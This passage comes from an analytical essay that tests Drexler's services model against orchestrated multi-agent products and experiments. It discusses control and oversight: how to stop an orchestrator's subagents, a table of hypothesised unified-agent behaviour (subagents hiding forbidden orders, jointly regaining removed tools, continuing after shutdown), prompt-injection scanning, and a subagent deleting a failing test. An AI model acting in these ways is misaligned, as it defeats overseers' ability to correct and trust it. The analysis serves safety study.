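
which ranks outcomes exactly as u does, whatever the scales are. With a proposer and a critic who disagreed, changing the units could reverse the group's preference. With agents who agree, it can't.

Copies that share a disposition can still conflict if that disposition is about their own work. For example, two copies that each try to finish their own task may compete for a limited budget. Instructions can also make copies behave differently, so one told to find faults may criticise work that another is defending.

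But the orchestrator usually writes those instructions. If a subagent's aim comes from the model, the other copies probably share it, and if it comes from the prompt, the orchestrator probably chose it. A subagent is really independent only if someone other than the orchestrator chooses a different model for it or writes a part of its instructions that the orchestrator can't change.

Even when a system has a single goal, people can read the commands and results, replace the model behind one subagent, or take away a tool. The harness can end any loop, but ending one subagent's loop may not stop the plan, because the orchestrator can start another subagent with the same instructions. To stop the plan, people have to stop the orchestrator and make sure none of its subagents is still running.

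### Whom a user can question

Drexler also argued that a client can choose which of several agents to ask. In an orchestrated system, that depends on how much of the system the user can access.

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator whether to buy a smaller firm, and one subagent finds a lawsuit that the final answer doesn't mention. A user who can open that subagent's session and ask what it found may learn about the lawsuit, but one who has to ask through the orchestrator gets another answer from the agent that left it out. The argument holds when users can question subagents directly and is much weaker when they can't.

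Reading a transcript falls somewhere in between. It shows what a subagent did, but the reader can't ask why it ignored a document or what it would have done with another week. Questioning the subagent also has limits, because it still has the orchestrator's instructions in its context and may repeat their assumptions. A better comparison would be a separate agent that receives the original documents but not the orchestrator's instructions, which is closer to Drexler's idea of consulting a competitor. The user can also take the question to another company's system, but that system would have to redo the work.

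Overseers and users may also have different access to the subagents. A developer who can question every subagent is dealing with several agents, even if customers see only one. The structure Drexler described can therefore exist for the people who run a system but not for its users.

### Later judgements of the services model

Matthew Barnett's main objection, in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, is about cost. In his hypothetical example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a developer can spend $999 billion on a general model and then adapt it to each task for $1 billion. A hundred tasks cost $100 trillion by the first route. By the second they cost

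$999 billion + 100 × $1 billion = $1,099 billion,

or about $1.1 trillion. Drexler's later calculation, in which a hundred small models cost as much to train as one large one, points the other way. The two differ over how much of their knowledge the specialists would have to learn separately. If most of it is shared, Barnett's calculation is the better guide.

Barnett concludes that most important AI systems will be modified versions of a few base models, so a fault in one base model could spread throughout the economy. But only a few firms can afford to build such models, which makes their development easier to control, and he thinks the two effects on safety may roughly cancel out. He still expects specialised systems, such as translators, because smaller models are cheaper to run. An AI chief executive, though, would probably benefit from being as general as possible. An orchestrator does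 a similar job, so the same reasoning counts against specialising it.

Barnett also credits Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than a single huge system that acts as a unified entity. A critic disputed this in 2023, arguing that copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and largely the same values, with no factions among them. Barnett replied that being general is different from being unified, since the copies weren't working together towards anything. That reply was fair at the time, but it is harder to apply to copies that an orchestrator has started for a common purpose.

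Drexler reassessed the report himself that year. He maintained that its abstract model fitted the facts well, and that general abilities make it easier to create specialised roles. But he accepted that language models had shown how a single system could have a broad range of skills, which weakened his argument that general agents would be much more complex to build than services. He also found it worrying that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could act out a dangerous agent, regardless of what theorems about rationality allow.

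*Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026) describes AI as a pool of resources and argues that training rewards models for performing tasks, not for surviving. It also argues that completing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended objective. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone produces a drive for power, but it doesn't help much if someone gives an orchestrator an open-ended assignment.

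Other recent work accepts Drexler's picture of many cooperating parts but concludes that the parts may together form an agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites his model as a precedent for general intelligence that arises as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills. It adds that such agents can form group agents, as people do in corporations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that a fully automated corporation could have beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members. On this account, the specialisation that leads Drexler to expect separate parts also makes coordination necessary, and group agency may easily emerge from coordination.

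A group can reach a position that most of its members reject. In an invented example, three AI reviewers decide whether to release a program, which they should do only if it works and is secure.

| | Does it work? | Is it secure? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the harness has the reviewers vote on each of the first two questions and releases any program that passes both, it will release this one, although two of the three reviewers would have held it back. Someone who read the reviewers' transcripts without knowing the voting rule would probably predict the wrong decision. This goes beyond the analysis of the orchestrator, where the whole had only the orchestrator's goals. But a voting rule in a harness is a few lines of ordinary code that people can read and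 change.

### Observations that would separate the two views

In 2019, McCluskey proposed testing Drexler's claim about modularity by counting the independently trained machine learning modules in a self-driving car. There should be more than ten if Drexler was right and fewer if he was wrong. McCluskey looked for the answer but found nothing clear. The same test can be applied to an orchestrated system by counting separately trained models rather than agents. Five subagents and an orchestrator that all run on one model count as one.

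He also suggested that if developers find they have to give their systems broad, long-term goals to compete, this is a warning sign that something is wrong with the services model and the risks are high.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops a statistical test for whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. The test looks for synergy, meaning information that the agents carry jointly but none carries alone. In the simplest case, two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows only one choice can do no better than guess the outcome, but can work it out from both.

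Riedl compared groups of agents under different prompts. Control groups showed synergy over time but little coordinated alignment between agents. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. When also prompted to think about what the others might do, the agents made complementary contributions directed at the shared goal. Changing the prompt can therefore turn a loose collection of agents into an integrated group without changing the model. The test can't show that a group has become a unified agent in the sense that worries Drexler's critics, because a well-run set of services would also make complementary contributions.

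Experiments that interfere with a running system would reveal more about its goals. In the table, "one agent" means a system in which every part serves the orchestrator's goal.

| Intervention | Expected from separate services | Expected from one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test each part alone, then predict how the whole will behave | The predictions are mostly right | The whole does things that no test of a part predicted |
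| Replace one subagent's model with another company's | Only that part of the work changes | The other agents work around the newcomer if it obstructs the plan |
| Have the orchestrator order something the user has forbidden | Some subagents refuse or tell the user | The subagents comply, or help to hide it |
| Withdraw a tool that the plan depends on | The system reports that it can't finish | The agents look together for another way to get the same access |
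| Declare the task finished | Work stops | Some agents continue, or leave notes for later runs |

A single result would rarely be decisive. An obedient subagent might carry out a forbidden order because nobody told it about the prohibition, and a well-trained orchestrator might stop when told to, even though all its subagents had served a single plan. The response to a withdrawn tool also needs careful interpretation, because a good contractor would look for a permitted alternative. It would be telling if several agents knew that people had deliberately removed access to the tool and cooperated to get it back.

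## How deployed products divide work among agents

Users can try some of those interventions themselves. In Claude Code, for example, they can change one subagent's model or remove one of its tools by editing a short text file. To interpret the result, they need to know how the product divides work, which developers explain in engineering posts, user documentation, and occasionally a training report. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, noted in March that coding agents widely supported subagents.

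### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's Research feature, which the company described in June 2025, was the system that looked up the board members of technology companies. It answers open-ended questions by searching the web and connected services such as Google Workspace.

Early versions of the lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so Anthropic's engineers wrote rules of thumb into its prompt. Finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can take more than ten subagents. The model can ignore these numbers. Anthropic also mentions guardrails against runaway agents but doesn't say whether the software enforces them.

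The engineers gave the agents general methods, such as looking through all available tools first and starting with short, broad searches. The lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each can make three or more tool calls at once. According to Anthropic, working in parallel at both levels cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

The citation agent is the part most like one of Drexler's services because it has a single job, linking claims to sources, and always does it at the end of a run. It is a limited check because it may detect a claim that has no source, but its job doesn't include looking for relevant documents that the report ignored.

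On an internal Anthropic evaluation, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Anthropic did not publish either score, so the gain could be from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

The system was also expensive to run. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. A multi-agent run therefore used roughly

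15 / 4 = 3.75

times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% therefore combines the benefit of dividing the work with the benefit of spending more on it. Separating the two takes experiments that give both systems the same budget.

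Anthropic thought at the time that this design suited most programming tasks less well than research, because programming has less work that can run in parallel. Its programming tool now relies on subagents anyway, partly to keep long outputs out of the main agent's context window.

### Subagents in Claude Code

A subagent in Claude Code has a definition and an assignment. The definition is a text file of standing instructions that can also name a model and list the permitted tools. Anthropic supplies definitions for a few built-in subagents, including Explore, which searches code and has no editing tools. Users can write their own definitions or ask Claude to write them. The main agent writes the assignment. Anthropic explains that even when a user picks a subagent by name, the user's message goes to the main agent, which writes the assignment from it.

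The main agent can also start a fork, a subagent that inherits the main agent's whole conversation, instructions, tools and model.

A subagent's definition file can name a different model from the main agent's, but the main agent can override that choice when it starts the subagent. For example, a user who wants an independent reviewer might assign code review to a different model, because the main agent's model might overlook its own mistakes. The main agent could still pick another model for the job. Users can prevent this with a setting that forces every subagent onto one model. They can also check which model a subagent is running on.

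By default, subagents inherit most of the main agent's tools, although those that run in the background get fewer. A subagent's definition can restrict its tools further. The definition can also set which actions need the user's approval, but these settings don't always apply. If the main conversation accepts file edits automatically or skips permission prompts, its subagents do the same, even if their definitions specify stricter settings.

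Subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. Normally no more than 20 can run at once, but the main agent can start any number over a session.

A subagent treats messages from the agent that started it as ordinary instructions, including corrections during a task. No agent's message counts as the user's approval or can change a subagent's permissions. The harness also scans every final report before the main agent reads it, because a subagent may have picked up hostile instructions from a web page or file. The scan flags text that imitates system messages or mentions certain permission settings, but it doesn't remove anything or determine whether the report is malicious.

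In the terminal, a panel shows running subagents, with nested ones displayed as a tree. Users can open a subagent's transcript, send it a message or stop it. If the main agent messages a subagent that the user has stopped, the harness rejects the message and reports the cancellation. Because users can question subagents directly, Drexler's argument about choosing whom to ask applies better here than to a product that shows only a final answer.

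### Agent teams in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams as experimental, and the feature is off by default. Once a user turns it on, most subagents that the main agent names start as teammates instead. Claude Code doesn't ask for confirmation, so a team can form during a job the user thought was ordinary delegation.

Teammates generally start with the lead's permission mode. Their requests for approval appear in the lead's session, where the user answers them. If the user refuses an action, the teammate can't get around the refusal by passing the action to another agent.

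If the lead agent in Claude Code is in planning mode when it starts a teammate, the teammate can only read until it has written a plan and requested approval. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without a review by the lead or anyone else. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

Teammates can't start further teammates, and the lead can't transfer its role. The user can redirect or stop any of them. If the lead asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate can refuse and explain why. Ordinary subagents can each have a separate copy of the project's files, but teammates share one copy, so Anthropic advises users to assign each teammate different files.

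### Codex compared

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar design with tighter default limits. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes the design as of May 2026. A sandbox here is a software boundary that limits what an agent's commands can reach.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to delegate | The main agent or the user | The user, by asking explicitly |
| Standing instructions | A definition from Anthropic or the user | A definition from OpenAI or the user |
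| Model | The main agent's by default; the definition or the main agent can change it | The main agent's by default; the definition can change it |
| Permissions | Inherited; a definition can restrict tools, but some settings of the main conversation override its permission mode | Inherited sandbox; a definition can specify read-only work, but the user's live settings override it |
| Layers of subagents | 3 | 1 |
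| Subagents at once | 20 | 6 open threads |
| Messages | Named subagents can write to one another | Codex routes follow-up instructions to subagents |
| User control | Open a transcript, write to the subagent or stop it | Inspect a thread, or ask Codex to steer or stop it |

OpenAI advises against raising the nesting limit without a specific need, because broad instructions can then set off repeated rounds of delegation.

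*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a June release added a "proactive" mode, in which Codex may start subagents without being asked. The limits on the number and depth of subagents still apply in this mode, and subagents still inherit the sandbox.

Codex also has an experimental tool for batches. The user supplies a spreadsheet and an instruction template, and Codex starts one subagent for each row. In a security review of 40 software components, for example, each subagent would get the same instructions with a different component's name filled in. Each subagent has 30 minutes by default and must report exactly once, in a fixed format if the user has set one. If it exits without reporting, Codex marks its row as an error.

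The batch tool comes closer to Drexler's model than anything else in either product. Someone can read all 40 assignments before the run begins, and the main agent doesn't invent any of them. The tool is less flexible, though, because it only suits jobs that a person can already divide into rows.

### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

User documentation covers prompts and settings but rarely training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, identifies only one industrial system among those it covers whose developer has explicitly disclosed how it trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. That system is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

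*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) trained only the orchestrator in this way. The subagents ran on fixed copies of the model saved earlier in training. The orchestrator received their outputs as observations, much as it would the contents of a web page. To save computing, the team started with small subagents and later moved to larger ones.

They froze the subagents because a final score is a poor guide to each agent's work. A subagent can do its part badly even when the final answer is correct, or well when it is wrong, so training all of them on the final score would reward some bad work and penalise some good work. It could also make training unstable.

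Freezing the subagents partly answers the objection that training services together would corrupt their reports. A frozen subagent can't learn from the final score to leave out an awkward document, but the orchestrator could still learn not to ask for one. If graders prefer confident answers about a merger, for example, the orchestrator might learn to request "evidence that the merger will succeed", and honest subagents would supply it. Moonshot reduces this risk by scoring tasks against known answers where it can.

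The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(result).

The result term scores the final answer. The parallel term rewards starting subagents, because orchestrators otherwise tend to do everything themselves. That reward can also encourage starting subagents with nothing useful to do, so the finish term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The developers gradually reduce the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training.

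Some invented scores show how this works. Early in training both weights are 0.3, and at the end they are 0.

| Orchestrator's behaviour | Parallel | Finish | Result | Early reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Starts many useless subagents | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Divides the task sensibly but clumsily | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

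The early reward encourages the orchestrator to practise delegation while it is still bad at it. By the end, delegation has to produce better results than working alone. In this example, the orchestrator would go back to working alone unless practice had raised its result with delegation above 0.6.

The developers also limit the number of "critical steps". For each stage of a run, they add the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent in that stage. If an orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage costs

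1 + 40 = 41

critical steps, although the agents took 63 steps altogether. Dividing the longest job into two jobs of 20 steps reduces the cost to

1 + 20 = 21,

with the total still at 63. The measure encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly. It also makes extra subagents almost free, because a hundred subagents taking 20 steps each would cost the same 21. Moonshot's general training method includes a separate reward for using fewer tokens.

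Many of the training tasks were too wide or too deep for a single agent to complete within its limits, though none included instructions to work in parallel.

On BrowseComp, the trained swarm scored 78.4%, while K2.5 alone scored 60.6%. But K2.5 alone reached 74.9% when the harness managed its context window, so the swarm's advantage over the better single agent was only 3.5 points. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many items of information, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and worked up to 4.5 times faster.

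Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. A run that reached both limits would average only 15 steps per subagent. The survey cites 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6, based on Moonshot's product material.

### What the documents leave out

Developers' documents describe what a product permits and what its defaults are, but not how often users change those defaults or how narrow the main agent's assignments usually are. A company could reveal more about the division of labour by publishing a thousand ordinary assignments, with private details removed, than by listing settings.

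User documentation also describes rules as if the software had always enforced them, and gaps in enforcement tend to appear only in notes about older versions. For example, Claude Code lets a project's subagent definitions connect to outside tool servers only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. Before version 2.1.238, it connected without checking whether the folder was trusted. Anyone who judged an earlier version by the current documentation would have overestimated its safety.

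The manuals for Claude Code and Codex also don't state whether their developers trained the models to work with copies of themselves. Without training records or experiments on the models, outsiders can't tell whether the objection about joint training applies to these products.

### Are the components specialised?

The agents in deployed products are mostly one general model in different roles, which is the default in both Claude Code and Codex. Moonshot's subagents come from earlier versions of the orchestrator's model, and the company presents the absence of predefined roles as an advantage.

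*ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a research system in which subagents' roles are temporary. The harness swaps a subagent's instructions and tools at each new assignment. A subagent that has finished browsing returns to a pool and can later become a reviewer, with its history of the earlier work intact.

The exceptions are modest. Anthropic's evaluation of Research used a smaller model for the subagents than for the lead, and one of OpenAI's examples assigns three different models to exploring code, reviewing it and checking documentation. All are general-purpose models, chosen largely for speed, cost or capability. The roles can also be vague. Willison couldn't tell how Codex's built-in "worker" differed from its "default" agent.

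A prompt and a short list of tools can still make a general model behave quite narrowly. A user can test how well Explore searches code by giving it practice questions, but the results don't fully predict how it will perform in a larger run, where the main agent writes the questions. Anthropic's engineers found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how subagents behaved. Most subagents therefore only partly meet the test for specialised components.

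Developers can train real specialists. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes the reverse of Moonshot's arrangement: the main agent stays frozen and developers train subagents to serve it. Many of these subagents search for documents, while others build up a memory or plan how the main agent should use its computing power. In the second stage of training QAgent, developers reward a search subagent if the frozen model answers correctly from the documents the subagent found. This produces a narrow component that developers can test and reuse. Because the subagent's score depends on whether the answer is correct, not on how convincing it sounds, hiding a relevant document raises the score only if the document would have misled the main agent.

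Biomni, the biomedical system that Drexler cites, is a different kind of exception, because its specialists are tools rather than agents. A biologist can test one of its software packages without the agent, and the package's developers can fix it without retraining the agent.

The general model still has to choose the right tool and give it suitable data. Suppose a gene-analysis program is right 95% of the time when it gets suitable data, and the model supplies suitable data 80% of the time. If unsuitable data never produces a right answer, the combination is right

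0.95 × 0.80 = 76%

of the time. The 95% might come from years of published tests. The 80% describes the model's judgement on this kind of request, and testing the program more thoroughly wouldn't reveal it. Biomni therefore passes the test for its tools, while its central model remains a generalist.

Kimi K2.5 also illustrates why separate specialists may be rare among the agents themselves. Moonshot generated example answers with several in-house expert models, then trained K2.5 on those answers. The specialists helped train the general model but are not part of the finished product. This supports the forecast that developers would combine the work of separate specialists in single models, although one company's method can't establish how common that is.

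### What bounds a subagent's task?

Usually, an instruction limits what a subagent works on, permissions limit what it can access or change, and a budget, if it has one, limits how much work it does. These limits differ a lot in strength.

Anthropic's sample definition for a database assistant instructs the subagent to refuse requests to change data. A short program also checks each command before it runs and blocks any that contains a word such as INSERT or DELETE. This check still applies if the subagent misunderstands the instruction or someone persuades it to ignore the instruction. But the program only looks for certain words in the command, so it could miss a command that runs a saved script containing the same operation.

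Restricting tools has a similar weakness. One of Anthropic's examples removes the tools for writing and editing files but keeps the command line, where many ordinary commands can still write files. To prevent a subagent from changing anything, people have to restrict the command line as well or confine the subagent to a read-only sandbox, which Codex offers as a setting.

Budgets are firmer while they last. A Claude Code definition can limit the number of turns, but the field is optional. When a subagent reaches its limit, the harness marks the output as partial, and the main agent can then resume the subagent. With a limit of 50 turns and three resumptions, a subagent could take

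50 × 4 = 200

turns on the same assignment. Since Claude Code sets no limit on the total number of subagents in a session, the work as a whole could go on much longer. *ArcticSwarm* sets limits on the whole run: 16 subagents over its lifetime, 1,200 turns for the orchestrator and a time limit for each question. Its harness also withholds the tool for sending the final report until late in the run.

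Product documents describe many ways to limit a subagent's time and access, but the scope of its task depends largely on how the main agent words the instructions. Drexler wanted developers to penalize side effects, but the documents describe no general penalty for them. A subagent told to "fix the failing test" might delete the test while staying within its turn limit and using only permitted tools. Codex's batch tool controls scope better because a person writes the template, though a mistake in the template would be repeated in every row.

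These products therefore partly pass the test of bounded tasks. Their default settings bound each subagent much better than they bound the project it contributes to.

### Does spawning develop a new service?

In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, an orchestrator that spawns a subagent writes the subagent's role and context but chooses its model and tools from existing ones. Most spawning is therefore closer to using an existing service than to developing a new one.

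How much of a subagent is new depends on where its role comes from. If the orchestrator starts a code reviewer from a definition that a team has used for months, only the assignment is new, just as Drexler's translation system would not become a new service with every book. If the orchestrator makes up a role on the spot, the subagent is untested, and Anthropic's finding about small changes to the lead agent suggests that the lack of testing can matter.

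Developers can reduce the risk by testing an orchestrator on many kinds of tasks, which indirectly tests the roles it tends to invent. Anthropic's engineers began testing the Research system with about 20 realistic queries. They judged outcomes more than individual steps, because two runs from the same prompt could take different but equally valid paths. Human testers found that early agents preferred websites written to rank highly in search results over more reliable academic sources. Such testing gives good evidence about the system's usual behaviour, but much less about an unusual subagent that an orchestrator first creates while serving a customer.

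Moonshot separates development from use, as Drexler recommended. It trains the orchestrator before releasing it, and the model does not change when it starts subagents. Anthropic also has an agent whose development work resembles what Drexler described. The agent tries a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrites the tool's description for other agents, which cut the time they took to complete tasks by 40%. People can inspect the new description before they adopt it.

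Some features of Claude Code mix product development with use. If a user asks Claude to write a new subagent definition during a session, Claude Code usually detects the file within seconds and can delegate the next task to the new subagent, with no test required first.

Memory has longer-lasting effects. A subagent's definition can give it a folder that persists between sessions and instructions to save notes there on what it learns. The next time the subagent starts, the harness loads the first part of those notes into its instructions. If a code reviewer wrongly notes that a certain security warning is harmless, later reviewers with the same definition may ignore the warning too, even though neither the model nor the definition has changed. A reviewer may therefore behave noticeably differently a few months after a team tested it. The feature is optional, and the notes are ordinary text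 files that people can read and correct.

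## Experiments on when splitting a task helps

A system of separate services suits tasks that divide easily. One designer can work on an aircraft's wings while another works on its seats if they only need to exchange a few figures. If every decision about one part changes the other, they have to talk so much that one designer might as well do both. Drexler expected complex work to divide well, whereas Ngo doubted that a task like writing his essay would. Researchers have since tested whether splitting a task helps by giving the same tasks to one agent and to several.

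### Where a task can be cut

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run as a graph. Each step is a point, and a line joins two steps if the later one depends on the earlier one, meaning that the later action would be noticeably worse had the agent never seen the earlier step. A line is a "bridge edge" if removing it would split the graph into two unconnected parts.

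Suppose a user wants a short profile of whoever painted a certain portrait.

| Step | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Search for records of the portrait | – |
| 2. Read the records | 1 |
| 3. Name the painter | 1, 2 |
| 4. Find biographies of the painter | 3 |
| 5. Read the biographies | 4 |
| 6. Write the profile and cite the biographies | 4, 5 |

The only connection between steps 1–3 and steps 4–6 is the painter's name, which passes from step 3 to step 4. That connection is a bridge edge, and a second agent could take over there. But if the profile also has to discuss how the portrait came about, step 6 depends on step 2 as well. The two halves then have two connections, so neither is a bridge edge, and a second agent that received only the name would write a worse profile.

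Cutting at a bridge edge saves context. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, and the agent takes in everything so far at each later step. One agent processes

0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15

thousand tokens of history. With two agents, each processes 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 thousand tokens of its own history, and the second also carries the 1,000 tokens from step 3 through its three steps:

3 + 3 + 3 = 9

thousand. Yuan and colleagues prove that a cut at a bridge edge never raises this cost. The proof assumes that someone knows the whole run in advance, and the cost leaves out the instructions that an orchestrator has to write for each subagent.

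Drexler's model also needs a bridge edge between two services, because a person could read the one small result that crosses it.

### What SAIGE gained

A real orchestrator has to guess where the bridge edges will be before the run produces them. In SAIGE, a method by Yuan and colleagues, the agent estimates after each step which later steps will use the result. If only one will, and cutting that link would split the graph in two, SAIGE spawns a subagent for the work on the other side of the link. Otherwise the agent continues alone. The parent waits while the subagent works and can retry if it fails. Agents look up one another's results only when they need them.

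The researchers compared SAIGE with a single agent and with three other methods of splitting tasks, all on the same harness, Codex. They allowed at most four agents and no nesting. They tested two models from summer 2026, and the scores below are for one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Tasks | One agent | Other splitting methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
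| Writing a software library from a specification (NL2Repo) | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports (Deep Research Bench II) | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday assistant work (AgentIF-OneDay) | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

Results with the other model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were similar. SAIGE gained 12.1 points on everyday work and 2.9 on research reports, but lost 2.0 points on command-line work and 0.8 on software libraries. Programming runs had fewer bridge edges because later steps kept using files and results from much earlier ones. SAIGE loses little on such tasks because it can leave them unsplit.

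SAIGE's gain on everyday work didn't come from reading more. With DeepSeek, it used 185 million input tokens and the single agent used 189 million, although SAIGE produced 3 million output tokens compared with the single agent's 2 million or so. The result for research reports is harder to interpret because SAIGE wrote nearly three times as much as the single agent, and some of its 3.7 extra points may come from the extra writing.

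Splitting a task in the wrong place can be worse than not splitting it. In one task, agents had to compile the game Doom to run on a simulated processor. The simulator's memory layout determined the right compiler settings, but the predicted graph left out that dependency. One agent therefore adjusted settings that weren't the problem while another kept rebuilding and testing the game, and neither had the information to break the cycle.

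More agents didn't help beyond a point either. On everyday work, SAIGE scored 62.5 with a limit of two agents, 69.3 with three, 71.8 with four, 67.3 with five and 64.0 with six. These tasks had 2.82 bridge edges on average, and cutting a graph at three bridge edges gives four pieces, which fits the peak at four agents. Letting subagents start their own subagents lowered the four-agent score to 66.4 with two layers and 63.2 with three. On research reports, using six agents instead of four lowered the score by 1.5 points and more than doubled the input tokens. Claude Code's default limits of three layers and 20 subagents at once allow far more than was useful in any of these tests.

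The bridge-edge explanation is less certain than the scores. The researchers identified dependencies by analysing finished runs, and the two runs they show in detail came from an agent working alone, which has no reason to keep its steps separable. A software team that agreed on interfaces first might produce a graph with many more bridge edges for the same program, much as Drexler's engineers would.

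### Five arrangements on one budget

Anthropic's figures for its research system don't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much came from using more tokens. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tried to separate the two by giving every arrangement of agents the same prompts, tools and reasoning budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the strongest.

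They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In the first, agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs. The second had an orchestrator with subagents. In the third, equals debated until they reached a consensus. The fourth was a hybrid in which an orchestrator's subagents could also message one another. The table shows relative changes, so +80.8% means that success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

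| Tasks | One agent's success | Separate agents | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Debating groups did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of group was −0.3%.

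The logs show why the results for financial analysis and Minecraft differed so much. To assess a merger, one subagent can read the news about regulators, another can read the company's filings, and a third can look at the effect on operations. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, move six blocks into place, and craft the wall. The orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another, and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent had anything useful to do.

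The equal budgets must have covered only part of the tokens that the systems used. Orchestrated systems took 27.7 turns on average and single agents took 7.2. Their success rates were almost the same, at 46.3% and 46.6%, but Kim and colleagues also report that the orchestrated systems had about a third as many successes per token, so they must have used more tokens in total. The budgets were also small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Runs this short probably seldom filled a context window, so the study tests division of labour without one of the main reasons for using subagents.

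Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task set. This threshold matched 94% of the cases they checked on the two programming benchmarks. But with only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of how well a single agent does from that of how easily the tasks divide, and the researchers treat the statistical term behind the threshold as a pattern rather than a confirmed effect. SAIGE's results also fit the threshold badly. Single agents scored 53.6 and 62.3 on everyday work, and splitting still added 18 and 12 points. The comparison is loose because those scores count satisfied criteria instead of completed tasks, but a fixed cutoff near 45% looks doubtful, and how easily a task divides seems to be the better guide.

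The study's formula is more useful for choosing between arrangements than for predicting scores. It correctly identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice, but explained only 37% of the variance in performance. A formula that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%.

Group size raised costs quickly. Turns grew with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a large group would multiply them by about

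2^1.724 ≈ 3.3.

In tests of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer in groups that debated. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that about eight agents is an efficient group size for building applications, but it measures efficiency by tokens per agent. Total token use kept rising as the group grew, and was higher with eight agents than with four.

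### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, debating groups 7.8 times and orchestrated systems 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from the tokens in the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They don't mean that separate agents failed 17 times as often. Separate agents succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates was

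(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18.

For an orchestrator with subagents it was

(1 − 0.463) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.537 / 0.534 ≈ 1.01.

On average, an orchestrator avoided nearly all the extra failures that separate agents produced, but failed about as often as one agent working alone.

An orchestrator did catch some kinds of mistake. Orchestrated systems lost track of an established fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for separate agents and 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Contradictions were also rarer with an orchestrator. But new errors appeared, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These affected 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid, where subagents could also message each other.

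The system joined the separate agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so the agents had no real chance to correct one another. The study therefore shows the danger of combining unchecked work, but it isn't evidence against using independent workers when something compares their answers.

### Which failures newer models have overtaken

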